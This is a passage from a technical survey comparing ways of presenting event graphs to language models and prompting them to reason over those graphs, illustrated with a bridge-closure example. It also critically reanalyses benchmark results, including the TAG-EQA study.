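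Markowitz and colleagues replaced the country names in their graphs with invented ones, which changed the overall results by 0.2%. Their questions were about random samples of facts, such as how many borders a country had in that graph, so outside knowledge helped little. Event questions are more like the causal case, because it is often possible to make a plausible guess.

### The early results with PaLM

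Work on serialisation draws heavily on *Talk Like a Graph* (Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi, 2023), which compared nine encodings on small random graphs. Its main model was PaLM with 62 billion parameters, a Google model now several generations old. When asked to list the nodes connected to a given node, the model scored 19.8% with edges written as pairs of node numbers and 53.8% with an "incident" encoding, which groups edges by node. It scored 4.0% with an encoding that gave the nodes first names and described edges as friendships.

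These scores are low. In the test of whether an edge existed, the correct answer was "no" 54% of the time, so always answering "no" would have beaten PaLM with every encoding when PaLM was given just the question. Models have since improved, and GPT-4o scored about 90% on a similar test of whether a graph contains a loop, with the graph written as a plain list of pairs.

Fatemi and colleagues also varied the rest of the prompt. Adding "Let's think step by step" lowered PaLM's average score on all six tasks. The largest drop was in detecting loops, from 76.0% to 32.3%. Worked examples had very different effects on different tasks, even with the same incident encoding:

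| Prompt | Count a node's edges | List connected nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 25.0% | 53.8% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Examples with answers only | 33.6% | 36.6% |
| Examples with written steps | 75.0% | 30.2% |

Counting has an obvious procedure, which the examples demonstrated. Most of the gain came from the written steps, since examples with answers alone added less than nine points. Listing the connected nodes only requires copying a line already in the prompt, so the extra text gave PaLM more chances to make mistakes. Because written steps helped with node degree but hurt with connected nodes, a paper that tested only one of these tasks would have given a misleading picture of their value.

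Two smaller experiments are relevant to event graphs. In the first, the edges had ten different relation names, such as "siblings" and "colleagues", instead of a single one. This mostly did no harm, which is mildly encouraging for graphs that mix "before", "causes" and "enables". In the second, PaLM had to list the nodes that were not connected to a given node. The prompt stated only which nodes were connected, so the model had to infer the rest, and it scored 0.5% at best.

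### Larger graphs and coloured nodes

A longer graph gives the model more to search and more irrelevant edges to ignore. Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built a benchmark called GraphGym with 202 tasks and up to four sizes of graph for each. Many tasks combine several simpler ones. With the graph in the prompt and an answer in words, accuracy fell at every step up in size:

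| Nodes | Approximate tokens | Average of six model families | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 66.7% | 83.5% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 38.8% | 57.6% |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 19.8% | 34.4% |
| 10,000 | 117,000 | 10.4% | 20.2% |

OpenAI's o4-mini was the best of these overall, and newer models would presumably start higher. The decline between 10 and 100 nodes is still striking because a 1,000-token prompt is short by current standards. Part of the difficulty is reading the graph. When Wang and colleagues asked models for programs to solve the tasks, the models extracted the graph correctly from the prompt only 54.5% of the time. Loading the graph from a file avoided that problem, but it wouldn't help a program decide what a vague event relation means.

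An event graph of one news story has tens of nodes, so it falls between the two smallest sizes. The tasks are also much harder than most questions about events, and the comparison suggests only that a graph with 100 events is riskier to put in a prompt than one with 10.

Zangari, Baghershahi and Medya (2026), in *Colorful Talks with Graphs*, try to help the model by adding a summary of each node's position. Every node starts with the label 1. In each round, a program looks at the node's own label and the sorted labels of its neighbours, then gives each distinct combination a number:

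new label of v = ID(label of v, sorted labels of v's neighbours)

ID numbers the combinations in sorted order, so nodes with more connections tend to get higher labels. In the bridge graph, we ignore the directions and treat all edges between the same two events as one. After the first round, the damage and the reopening have label 1 because each has one neighbour, and the other three events have label 2. After the second round, the closure and the protest still have label 2, but the loss of trade has label 3 because both its neighbours had label 2.

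The program then scales the labels to a range of colours and writes the colour words into the prompt. The damage and the reopening might both be "blue", the closure and the protest "green", and the loss of trade "red". The colours show how central an event is, but they don't distinguish the first event from the last.

With GPT-4o, the method made little difference to graph puzzles. Accuracy on detecting loops rose from 91.5% with the better of two standard encodings to 93.0% with both labels and colours. On shortest paths, plain numerical labels raised accuracy from 87.8% to 91.9%, and colours did less well. Accuracy on counting triangles fell slightly.

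The gains were larger when models had to guess the topic of a paper from its place in a citation network. In one test, the model scored 49.0% with a list of edges, 63.6% with numerical labels and 68.9% with colours. Replacing the colour words with codes such as "Hue 3" cut the score to 15.2%, and replacing them with people's names cut it to 6.3%, although the groups of nodes were the same. This is good evidence that wording matters, but it is odd that the model did so much worse with uninformative names than with no labels at all. The names may have misled it.

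Zangari and colleagues also cut the graph down to the target paper and its immediate neighbours. The colour version then scored 75% and the edge list scored 30%. The edge list scored 45% when it covered nodes up to three steps away. Every score in this comparison is a multiple of five points, so the test was probably small. The colours may preserve some information about the nodes that were cut, because the program computes them from the wider graph. No one has shown that the colours help with event graphs, whose nodes already have informative names.

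### Replacing the text with vectors

A soft prompt, like the one Lei and Huang use alongside their tables, avoids the choice of notation altogether. A graph neural network gives each event a vector and repeatedly mixes it with the vectors of its neighbours. A simple version of one round is

h_v′ = σ(A h_v + B Σ h_u)

where h_v is the event's current vector, the sum covers every event u with an edge into v, A and B are learned matrices, and σ replaces negative numbers with zero. After one round, the vector for the loss of trade reflects the closure. After two, it also reflects the damage. A network can have a separate B for each relation, so that "causes" and "before" have different effects.

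These vectors usually have the wrong length for the language model. If the graph network uses 256 numbers for each event and the language model uses 4,096 for each token, a projection has to convert one into the other:

p_v = W h_v

Here W is a 4,096-by-256 matrix of about a million learned numbers. The resulting vectors go in front of the word vectors, and the model processes them all together. The edges take up no text, and a network can also compress the whole graph into a fixed number of vectors. The order of the edges makes no difference, because a sum is the same in any order.

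This method requires training, because with a random W the vectors would be noise to the language model. Training compares the model's answers with the correct ones and sends the error back through the model to adjust W, A and B. The language model can stay frozen, as in Lester and colleagues' soft prompts, but the trainer needs access to its internal calculations, which rules out most commercial models. A projection trained for one model also won't fit another, and people can't read the vectors to check for wrong edges, as they can with a table.

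Porras-Valenzuela, Arora and Ribeiro (2026) go further than a soft prompt in *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings*. Their system, GREG, keeps the node names as text but drops the list of edges. It adds projected graph vectors to the node names at every layer of the language model and limits which node names can influence each other according to their distance in the graph. They started from the 7-billion-parameter G1 model and trained on 70,400 examples of simple tasks, then on harder puzzles, adjusting part of the language model.

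GREG could still do simple local tasks in graphs with 2,000 nodes, although the largest graph in training had 440. Text-based versions declined sharply as graphs grew. But GREG did worse on some other tasks, especially counting edges, where exact-match accuracy fell by 20%. It is also a complicated method to use for a news story with 26 events, which fits easily into a prompt.

### Choosing a format for event graphs

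For an off-the-shelf model, a plain list of edges or a list grouped by event is a sensible default. The case against matrices is fairly strong, since they did badly both in abstract puzzles and in Sheth and colleagues' causal graphs. The case for any particular winner is weak. In Markowitz and colleagues' tests of country facts, the best format differed between models, and neither those tests nor the puzzles included a passage alongside the graph. Someone with a real application should try two or three formats on a sample of their own questions. (AMRs raise a similar choice between their original notation and a description in plain language.)

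If most questions are about why something happened, it makes sense to group the edges by effect, as in "protest: caused by loss of trade". In Herbst and colleagues' puzzles, listing every edge in both directions lengthened the prompt and lowered the fine-tuned models' scores, especially on counting edges, so it may be a poor way to cover all questions.

Chronological order is the natural choice for events. Breadth-first order has shown an advantage only on abstract graphs, and in a simple chain like the bridge story the two orders are the same. Listing events chronologically may also help with flashbacks, where the models in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* did worst. However, a chronological list reveals part of the answer, so an experimenter who removes the edges to see whether they matter should also shuffle the events.

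Short descriptions such as "council closes bridge" make better names than bare codes unless space is tight. This advice is based on the causal graphs. *Talk Like a Graph* found that using numbers as names helps with counting, but that finding is about puzzles and has little bearing on events. If a story has two closures, a code or date can tell them apart. An instruction to use only the listed relations might reduce invented causal links, although Sheth and colleagues' sample prompt already had one.

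Pruning is the most obviously appealing option because accuracy falls quickly with graph size in GraphGym, but that evidence again comes from abstract problems. One safe way to prune is to state once that causes and enabling events come before their effects. This makes the four "before" edges in the bridge graph unnecessary and halves the length of the list, though the model then has to make a small inference whenever a question concerns time.

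Cutting events is riskier. Suppose the question is whether the damage led to the reopening, and the prompt keeps only those two events and their immediate neighbours. It then includes the closure and the protest but omits the loss of trade that links them. A better rule is to keep the neighbours and every event on a path between the two events in the question. This works only if the extractor found the path, and it doesn't work for summary requests, which don't provide a pair of events to start from.

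## Getting the model to reason over the graph step by step

To answer "Did the damage lead to the reopening?", a model has to follow four edges of the bridge graph in turn, however well the prompt lays out the graph. The prompt can let the model answer directly or have it write out the steps.

### Four procedures for one question

The least effort goes into a self-made graph. The prompt contains the passage and an instruction:

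```
(bridge passage)
List the events and the causal links between them.
Then answer: did the damage lead to the reopening?
```

A good response would look like this:

```
damage -> closure: causes
closure -> loss of trade: causes
loss of trade -> protest: causes
protest -> reopening: enables
These links form a path from the damage to the reopening, so yes.
```

The links, including any mistakes in them, are written out before the model answers, so it can refer back to them.

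The prompt can also supply the graph, with numbered edges and a worked example that cites them:

```
R1 damage causes closure
R2 closure causes loss of trade
R3 loss of trade causes protest
R4 protest enables reopening

Example from another story: did the frost lead to the power cut?
R7 frost causes leak. R9 leak causes power cut. Yes.

Did the damage lead to the reopening?
```

The model should then write "R1 damage causes closure", "R2 closure causes loss of trade" and so on, ending with "Yes". A program can use the numbers to check that every cited edge exists and starts where the previous one ended, but it can't check whether the edges accurately reflect the passage.

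A third procedure spreads the work over several calls. Koupaee, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Graph based Event Reasoning using Semantic Relation Experts*, give four calls the same text but different instructions. One concentrates on the order of events, one on events that share a participant, one on preconditions and one on unstated common sense. The precondition prompt might read:

```
(bridge passage)
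Which events would probably not have happened without an earlier one?
List the causal links this suggests, with reasons.
```

For the reopening, the first round could produce these proposals:

| Call | Link | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Order | protest -> reopening | The protest came first |
| Shared participant | closure -> reopening | The council did both |
| Precondition | closure -> reopening | Only a closed bridge can reopen |
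| Common sense | protest -> reopening | Councils respond to pressure |

Each call then receives the others' proposals and revises its own list, for up to three rounds. A final "judge" call compiles the graph. The precondition proposal is good, but the eight-edge bridge graph leaves it out.

Finally, the model can write code that queries the graph. If the variable `G` contains the Python version of the bridge graph, the prompt can simply ask for code that answers the question, and the model might write:

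```
keep = {"causes", "enables"}
H = nx.DiGraph((a, b) for a, b, d in G.edges(data=True)
               if d["relation"] in keep)
nx.shortest_path(H, "damage", "reopening")
```

The program returns the five events in order. In a more restricted version, the model calls ready-made tools, such as a function that lists an event's effects, and needs four calls to reach the reopening. Code doesn't skip steps in a chain, but someone still has to decide which relations count as "leading to" something, and if "enables" is missing from the first line, the program finds no path.

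### Drawing the graph first

*Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested early versions of these ideas on NLGraph, the paper's own benchmark of graph puzzles in plain English. The main model was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which is now very old.

Their Build-a-Graph Prompting adds one sentence after the puzzle's list of edges: "Let's construct a graph with the nodes and edges first." Algorithmic Prompting describes a suitable method, such as depth-first search, ahead of the worked examples. They added each to a prompt that already had examples with written steps:

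| Prompt | Detecting a cycle | Shortest path | Hamilton path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 66.8 | 51.5 | 24.0 |
| With Build-a-Graph | 72.4 | 55.8 | 22.3 |
| With Algorithmic Prompting | 71.8 | 51.7 | 22.1 |

The shortest-path scores include partial credit. Neither instruction helped the model find a Hamilton path, which is much harder to find because it must visit every node exactly once. The bare question, with no examples or steps, scored higher on that task than any other prompt.

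The paper reports relative gains of 3.07% to 16.85% on the two easier tasks. The largest is a rise from 63.3% to 74.0% on medium-sized cycle problems. Prompts whose examples gave only answers, with no written steps, averaged 70.3% on cycles, just two points below Build-a-Graph. Constructing the graph in these puzzles also meant little more than copying edges from the prompt, whereas a model given the text about the bridge has to find the events and relations first.

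Wang and colleagues suspected that the model was using how often the prompt mentioned two nodes to judge whether they were connected. They wrote two sets of 120 problems in which this method would tend to give the wrong answer. One set asks about the two ends of a chain, which are connected but rarely mentioned. The other asks about nodes in separate dense clusters, which are mentioned often but have no path between them. When the model wrote out its steps, its accuracy was 85.3% on ordinary problems, 85.0% on the clusters and 40.8% on the chains.

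This result is worrying because the bridge graph is a chain, but counting mentions can't fully explain it. The right answer is "yes" for every chain and "no" for every pair of clusters, so the model said "yes" to 41% of the chains and 15% of the clusters. If it had relied on mentions alone, it would have said "yes" more often to the clusters. Part of the drop probably comes from a general tendency to answer "no". That tendency seems to have reversed when the prompt asked for steps but gave no examples, with 92.5% on chains and 52.5% on clusters.

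NLGraph has since become easy for a model that can run code. In *Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini scored 41.4% when it worked through the puzzles in words and 99.3% when it used code. To use code, it first designed an algorithm without seeing the particular graph, then wrote one program to extract the data and another to run the algorithm. On 239 programming-contest problems, most of which no ready-made graph function can solve, it scored 14.3% in words and 33.7% with code.

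### Four experts and a judge

Koupaee and colleagues' procedure deals with real news events, so it is much closer to the bridge example. They tested it on CRAB, a dataset of about 2,700 pairs of events from news articles with human ratings of causality. Ratings above 50 counted as causal, and the reverse of every causal pair counted as non-causal, so a model also had to get the direction right. The scores below are macro F1, averaged over graphs:

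| Procedure | GPT-4o | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt for the whole graph | 71.5 | 61.4 |
| A separate question for each pair | 72.7 | 58.2 |
| Experts without discussion | 74.2 | 69.7 |
| Discussion without specialisms | 75.5 | not reported |
| Experts with discussion | 79.2 | 72.5 |

Both parts of the procedure help. GPT-4o still scored between 77.3 and 78.9 when the researchers removed any one expert, so no single expert is essential. In a sample of the discussions, the temporal expert started with the least accurate list and finished with the most accurate. The precondition expert was easier to mislead, and two-thirds of its revisions were wrong.

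The researchers then used the graphs to judge whether a further event was likely, counting it as likely if the model could place it in the causal graph. On questions about future events, this method was right 62.7% of the time, compared with 51.3% for GPT-4 when asked directly. People scored 74.6%, and a fine-tuned version of BERT, a much older and smaller model, scored 67.4%. When the task was to pick the next event from several options, with the context supplied, the graph method scored 61%, compared with 38% for a single prompt that asked for a causal chain.

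These are large gains over the prompts, but the graph method also uses far more computation. It extracts events, runs several rounds of discussion, compiles a graph and tries to insert the new event, while the baselines mostly use one model call. A fairer baseline would let the same four experts discuss the article for just as long and then answer without building a graph. This evidence supports the use of discussion more strongly than the use of a graph.

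### Letting the model query the graph

In *Actions Speak Louder than Prompts*, Finkelshtein, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025) compared prompts, fixed tools and code on fourteen datasets. The model had to guess a node's category, such as a paper's topic, from the node's text and its neighbours' text and known categories. In the code condition, each node is a row in a table. The model writes a short query, reads the result and repeats this until it is ready to answer.

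In one log, the model has to classify a paper about using reinforcement learning to schedule jobs. It reads the title and guesses "reinforcement learning". It then looks up the categories of the paper's neighbours, finds that four of the five known categories match its guess, and answers.

These are the accuracies of OpenAI's o4-mini on some of the datasets, taking the best prompt and the better of two tool sets in each case:

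| Dataset | Prompt | Tools | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (papers) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 85.2 |
| PubMed (papers) | 91.8 | 91.9 | 89.9 |
| Cornell (web pages) | 84.2 | 91.3 | 92.7 |
| Washington (web pages) | 84.4 | 80.4 | 82.0 |
| Photo (products) | 86.0 | 81.3 | 86.4 |
| Wiki-CS (articles) | 81.7 | 80.5 | 82.2 |

The code method did best overall, but it was often within a point or two of the best prompt and sometimes behind it. Its clearest advantage is that it needs far fewer tokens on large graphs. It used 57,100 tokens, while including everything within two steps of a Wikipedia article would have taken about 1,157,000. This advantage mostly disappears for the event graph of a news story.

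The gap between the methods was wider on a shortest-path test, where the code method made no errors at any distance and the prompt method failed whenever the two nodes were more than two steps apart. In those cases the second node was missing from the prompt, so the model didn't have the information it needed to find the path.

*Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) made a better comparison, because the whole graph was in the prompt. One task was to find the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all the nodes. On graphs of 81 to 120 nodes, GPT-5 mini's most common answer over several attempts was always right when it used code and never right when it worked in words. The models could evidently find the right method but made mistakes when carrying out hundreds of small steps. A question about the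 bridge takes four steps, so code would help much less.

### Where the steps help, and where they go wrong

Writing out the steps splits a hard question into several easy ones. Once the model has written "R2 closure causes loss of trade", it only needs to find an edge that starts at loss of trade. If it answered immediately, it would have to find and connect all four edges before writing its first word.

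Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, separated the benefit of steps from the benefit of a graph. They used 2,417 questions that each require two to four facts from different paragraphs. A gold graph for each question lists the smaller questions to answer first and shows which depend on which. Llama 3.1 70B answered ten times under each condition, and the most common answer counted:

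| Prompt | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 46.2% |
| Written steps | 57.2% |
| Gold sub-questions | 55.0% |
| Gold sub-questions and their dependencies | 56.2% |

The steps added eleven points, and a correct graph added nothing further. But this graph contains questions without their answers, while an event graph states relations that may themselves be the answer. The result is therefore more a reason for caution about using graphs as plans than about using them to supply facts.

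A wrong early step can spoil everything after it. Liu and colleagues also used the graph to control the computation. The model answers each sub-question ten times for every set of earlier answers that the question depends on, and a program combines the results:

p(y) = Σ Π p(aᵢ | answers that step i depends on)

Here y is a possible final answer and aᵢ is the answer at step i. The product covers all the steps, and the sum covers every combination of intermediate answers. This method did better than ordinary written steps on questions with two facts (an F1 of 74.2 against 71.7) but worse on questions with four (49.9 against 57.7), where later steps often built on wrong answers. The method is still good at locating mistakes. When the final answer was wrong, the step with the least agreement among its samples was the first mistake 70% of the time.

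A model can also skip an edge. It might write "the damage caused the closure, and the closure caused the protest" and still answer correctly that the damage led to the reopening. But it would probably answer incorrectly if then asked whether the protest depended on the loss of trade. When Liu and colleagues supplied all the sub-questions and answers and asked only for the dependencies, Llama 3.1 70B replaced a dependency with a shortcut in 19.2% of graphs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5 and 1.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

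Building the whole graph from the question and paragraphs was harder. Claude recovered 92% of the gold dependencies on questions with two facts and 81% on questions with four. Llama's rate fell from 78% to 34%, often because it left out steps.

Even a flawless trace can end in the wrong answer. A model might cite all four edges and then write "no", perhaps because in its last step it treats enabling something as different from leading to it. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, measured how often this last step fails, using tasks in which a simple program can compute the answer that a model's written steps imply. When Qwen3 32B traced a short computer program line by line and then stated the program's output, its answer matched its own trace only 66% of the time. When it filled in a marking scheme and then gave the total, the two matched 85% of the time.

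### Changing an edge to see if the answer changes

Even when the trace matches the answer, the model may have worked out the answer from the passage and written a trace to fit it. An experimenter could test this by changing the trace. In the bridge example, they could delete the edge from the loss of trade to the protest and ask again whether the damage led to the reopening. If the model relies on the edges, its answer should change to "no".

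Somov and colleagues did this with marking schemes, fact-checking questions, table queries and program traces. Let m be the structure that the model wrote, y its answer and C(m) the answer that m implies. After the edit, the structure is m* and the model's new answer is y*. Their strict score is the share of cases in which

C(m) = y and C(m*) = y*

Across twelve models, the strict score averaged 18 to 23 points below the share that matched before the edit on three of the four tasks. The largest model, Qwen3 235B, matched its own program traces 74% of the time but passed the strict test only 16% of the time. It could compute the output directly from the program, so it had little need for the trace. The larger models followed edits to the marking schemes much better, since the total depends on the scheme. A question about events, with the passage still in the prompt, is more like the program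 case.

Stronger instructions did not reliably help. Telling Qwen3 8B to treat the structure as the most reliable source raised its strict score from 52% to 63% on marking but lowered it from 31% to 21% on fact-checking. Training the model to prefer answers that followed the edits raised the marking score to 73% and left the fact-checking score at 29%. When the model instead only had to copy the structure correctly and pass it to a program that computed the answer, the gap between the two measures fell below three points in most cases.

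None of these structures was an event graph, but two experiments with graphs gave similar results. Liu and colleagues compared Llama's edges with the gold ones on 446 questions for which Llama had produced at least one wrong dependency. Using Llama's edges instead of the gold ones lowered F1 only from 62.2 to 62.0 when the edges were text in the prompt, but from 65.7 to 59.9 when they controlled the computation.

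Finkelshtein and colleagues randomly shuffled all the edges in their graphs. On Cora, accuracy with a two-step neighbourhood in the prompt fell from 83.4% to 44.5%, far below the 64.2% that o4-mini scored with no neighbours. Accuracy with code fell from 85.2% to 56.5%. The model clearly used the edges, even when they lowered its accuracy.

The difference probably depends on what the model can use besides the graph. Llama had the paragraphs and could infer the order of the steps from them. In Cora, the neighbours' categories were often better evidence than the paper's own title, so false neighbours easily misled the model.

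Whether a model should follow the graph when an edge is missing depends on why it is missing. If an editor removed the link between the loss of trade and the protest because it was wrong, the answer should change. If the extractor simply missed the link, the model should still answer "yes" because the passage supports it. Falling back on the passage therefore protects against bad extraction but makes corrections less effective. It is better to compute the answer from the graph with code if people need to be able to correct the graph, and to leave the graph as text beside the passage if the extractor is poor.

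### Models that already reason

Many current models write a long reasoning trace before answering, whether or not the prompt asks for one. This built-in reasoning helps a lot on graph problems. Zhang and colleagues tested models on nine kinds of problem with graphs of 8 to 160 nodes. On graphs of 51 to 80 nodes, Qwen3 32B's most common answer was right 43% of the time with reasoning switched on and 13% with it off. On graphs of 81 to 120 nodes, it was right 27% and 8% of the time. The gap was smaller between the separate reasoning and ordinary versions of Qwen3 235B, which scored 58% and 48% on the larger graphs.

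Step-by-step reasoning also helps with less mechanical tasks. In Finkelshtein and colleagues' study, it raised the average accuracy of Phi-4 and Qwen by six to eight points, with prompts and with code. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it raised the share of dependencies recovered by Qwen3 32B from 70.5% to 74.5%.

Reasoning models still make the same kinds of mistakes. Qwen3 32B rarely chose the wrong algorithm, but on the harder problem types it often lost track of its progress or left out cases. More than a fifth of its errors on those problems came from misremembering the graph. The models also spent much of their traces checking their own work, but in most cases fewer than 30% of these checks found an earlier error. The rest mainly repeated what the model had already written.

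Longer prompts hurt performance even when the graph stays the same. Zhang and colleagues kept graphs at 80 nodes and 200 edges but gave the nodes increasingly long names. On one task, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 100% with prompts of 4,000 tokens to 22% with 64,000. Few event graphs are nearly that long, but the result is a good reason not to paste a whole sentence into every node. Choosing among four formats, including edge lists and tables, made little difference to these models, so the advice about notation may matter less for them than for the older and fine-tuned models.

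All these comparisons switch the model's own reasoning on or off, so they don't show whether a reasoning model also benefits from being told to list the edges or cite them one by one. The instruction probably adds little accuracy on a question as short as the one about the bridge, since the model would trace the path anyway. It may still be worth including, because a program or a reader can then check the specific edges cited in the final answer.

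## Answering questions about events and time

Questions about events, such as "Did the protest happen while the bridge was closed?", are convenient for testing a graph because they have definite answers. In TAG-EQA, Kadam and Ferraro gave language models thousands of these questions along with a passage, a graph or both. TAG-EQA is one of the few direct tests of whether an event graph in the prompt improves the answers, but its results are much weaker than its abstract suggests.

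### Nine prompts for each question

The passages and graphs come from TORQUESTRA, a dataset that Regan, Hwang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Causal schema induction for knowledge discovery*. Eight students drew causal graphs for short news passages, using common sense as well as the text. The hand-made part has about 3,000 passages and 24,000 causal relations, an average of about eight per graph, like the bridge graph. Each edge is an "enables" or "blocks" relation. In "The rebels ousted the leader to end the conflict", for example, the ousting blocks the conflict.

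These edges don't include times. To answer the question about the protest, a model would have to follow the edges from the closure to the protest and the reopening, and infer that the bridge was still closed when the owners protested.

Kadam and Ferraro combine three inputs (passage, graph or both) with three prompting strategies. Zero-shot prompts contain only instructions, the input and the question. Few-shot prompts add three example questions with answers, and chain-of-thought prompts also ask for written steps. The full set has 477,549 combinations of question and prompt, which is exactly nine times 53,061, so there are probably about 53,000 different questions. These are the scores on that set for QwQ, a model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters:

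| Strategy | Passage | Graph | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 66.8% | 78.8% | 74.5% |
| Few-shot | 70.2% | 70.5% | 79.4% |
| Chain-of-thought | 65.8% | 72.7% | 74.8% |

Adding the graph to the passage raised accuracy by 7.7 to 9.2 points, depending on the prompting strategy. Compared with few-shot prompting, asking the model to reason step by step lowered accuracy by more than four points, both with the passage alone and with the passage and graph together. It raised accuracy only when the model had the graph without the passage, by about two points.

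The other models gained much less from the graph:

| Model and strategy | Passage | Graph | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL, zero-shot | 54.1% | 58.0% | 52.6% |
| T5-XXL, few-shot | 58.5% | 57.5% | 51.9% |
| T5-XXL, chain-of-thought | 55.2% | 56.9% | 50.4% |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 58.7% | 56.8% | 58.8% |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot | 52.7% | 63.0% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o, chain-of-thought | 72.3% | 71.1% | 70.6% |

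T5-XXL, an older Google model, always did worse with the passage and the graph than with the passage alone. The prompts were probably not cut off, since even the longest type averaged 337 tokens and the model's limit is about 1,000. The GPT models were scored on a subset of 1,024 questions to save money. Adding the graph to few-shot prompts raised GPT-3.5's score by 6.6 points but lowered GPT-4o's by 1.7.

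The GPT rows also can't show whether written steps help, because GPT-3.5 answered without them and GPT-4o, a stronger model, answered with them. The change of model could explain the whole rise from 52.7% to 72.3% with the passage alone.

### When "no" is usually right

The correct answer is "no" for 73.5% of the questions. A program that always answered "no" would therefore score higher than QwQ did with the passage alone under all three strategies. It would also beat every T5 score and, if the smaller set has the same balance of answers, every GPT score. With both inputs, QwQ beat this program by 1.0 point with zero-shot prompts, 5.9 with few-shot prompts and 1.3 with chain-of-thought.

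This makes the gains hard to interpret. Suppose a model ignores the question and answers "no" with probability q. Its expected accuracy is

0.735q + 0.265(1 − q)

which rises from about 66% at q = 0.85 to 73.5% at q = 1. A graph could have this effect just by making the model more reluctant to say "yes". That is quite plausible here, because the average graph leaves out about five of the passage's events, and a model may well answer "no" when it can't find an event in the graph.

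Accuracy can even rank the worse of two models higher. In an invented example, one model correctly answers 79% of the questions whose answer is "yes" and 67% of those whose answer is "no", for an accuracy of 70.2%. Another gets 39% and 94% right, for an accuracy of 79.4%. The first is better at telling the two kinds of question apart, since it averages 73% across them and the second averages 66.5%. Kadam and Ferraro don't report separate scores for the two kinds, so their results don't show whether QwQ's improvement from 70.2% to 79.4% hides a similar decline in telling them apart. The higher score does at least require some ability to identify the "yes" questions.

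The only graph printed in full is a weak example of the method. The question is whether supporters "gathered" while the organisers of a festival made a statement, but none of the graph's six edges includes the gathering or the statement. The prompt's example questions are about the same passage, and one of them shows that music caused people to come. If the other prompts are similar, the examples give the model facts about the passage as well as showing it how to answer.

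### The gain disappears in the smaller set

Kadam and Ferraro also ran QwQ on the 1,024-question subset, where adding the graph to the passage didn't help at all:

| Strategy | Gain, full set | Gain, subset |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | +7.7 | −0.3 |
| Few-shot | +9.2 | −0.2 |
| Chain-of-thought | +9.0 | −1.7 |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain this. With 1,024 questions, the margin of error on a score is about three points, but QwQ's few-shot score with the passage alone was eight points higher on the subset (78.3%) than on the full set (70.2%). The researchers chose the subset to cover different types of question, so its mix may differ from that of the full set. If so, the benefit of the graph depends heavily on the mix. Kadam and Ferraro's suggestion that graphs help less "under data constraints" doesn't explain the result, because nobody trained QwQ on these questions and the size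 of a test set can't change a model's answers.

The paper also reports two zero-shot scores for QwQ with the graph alone, 78.8% in the main results and 66.8% in an appendix table. The lower figure is the same as the score with the passage alone. It could be a copying error, since the text repeats the higher figure. But the score on the subset was 68.1%, which is much closer to the lower one.

The abstract's claim of gains of up to 12% in zero-shot settings depends on the higher number, because the 12% is the difference between 78.8% and 66.8%. The claim of an 18% gain with chain-of-thought doesn't match any comparison within one model. The largest such gain is QwQ's 9.0 points, a relative gain of 14%. A gap of 18 points appears only between GPT-4o with a graph and steps and GPT-3.5 with the passage and examples, which differ in model, input and strategy. The abstract also reports an average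 gain of about 5%, but adding the graph to the passage raised accuracy by an average of only 2.0 points across the nine rows in the two tables of scores above.

Kadam and Ferraro are right to warn that results with human-made graphs overstate how well the method works. But "upper bound" isn't strictly accurate, because an extractor that included events the annotators left out could do better on questions about those events.

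### Did the models write steps?

The sample chain-of-thought prompts, which show no worked steps, are probably simplified versions of the real ones. According to the paper's figures, the real prompts are 94 to 110 tokens longer than the few-shot prompts, which is close to the 92 tokens that three examples with traces of about 31 tokens each would add.

A more serious problem is that QwQ may have reasoned under every prompting strategy. *TimelineReasoner* (2026) lists it, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as models that use explicit chain-of-thought. Kadam and Ferraro describe it only as a chat model and don't report turning off its reasoning. The difference between the few-shot and chain-of-thought scores may therefore reflect a change in the style of reasoning rather than the effect of reasoning itself.

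The way they extracted answers could also distort the scores. They looked for the phrase "Therefore, the final answer is" and, if it was missing, took the first standalone "yes" or "no" in the response. A response without that phrase but containing "there is no link between these events" would then count as a "no", whatever the model concluded. On this dataset, that "no" would usually be marked correct.

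Kadam and Ferraro also break down their results by question type, and report that QwQ and the GPT models did best on categories such as causal questions and questions about the past. But according to the captions, the charts compare prompts that have the passage and no steps with prompts that have the passage, the graph and steps, so they don't separate the effect of the graph from that of the steps.

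### Training a model to write a timeline

Xiong, Payani and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Learn Temporal Reasoning*, have the model produce the graph itself. Their system, TG-LLM, trains Llama 2 13B to turn a story into a temporal graph and then to answer from that graph. The graph is a timeline, with the start and end of each event on separate lines:

```
1942  John Thompson owned Pearl Network: start
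1947  John Thompson was married to Sophia Parker: start
1953  John Thompson was married to Sophia Parker: end
1967  John Thompson owned Pearl Network: end
```

If the question is whether he owned the company for longer than he was married, the model writes 1967 − 1942 = 25 and 1953 − 1947 = 6, and answers "true". At this stage the model is given the timeline instead of the story, so it cannot use any event the timeline omits. To reduce this risk, the system builds the timeline around key terms from the question.

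Training the model to write timelines requires stories with known timelines. Xiong and colleagues took dated facts from a public database, changed the names so that models couldn't rely on memory, and had GPT-3.5 write a story from each set of facts. A program then generated about 30 questions per story. The dataset, TGQA, has 400 stories for training and 100 each for validation and testing. Its stories are easier to convert into timelines than real news, because GPT-3.5 wrote them from lists of dated events.

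For the reasoning stage, GPT-3.5 wrote several traces for each training question. Xiong and colleagues discarded those that reached a wrong answer and scored the rest:

score(c) = log P(a\*) + γ log [P(a\*) / P̄(a′)]

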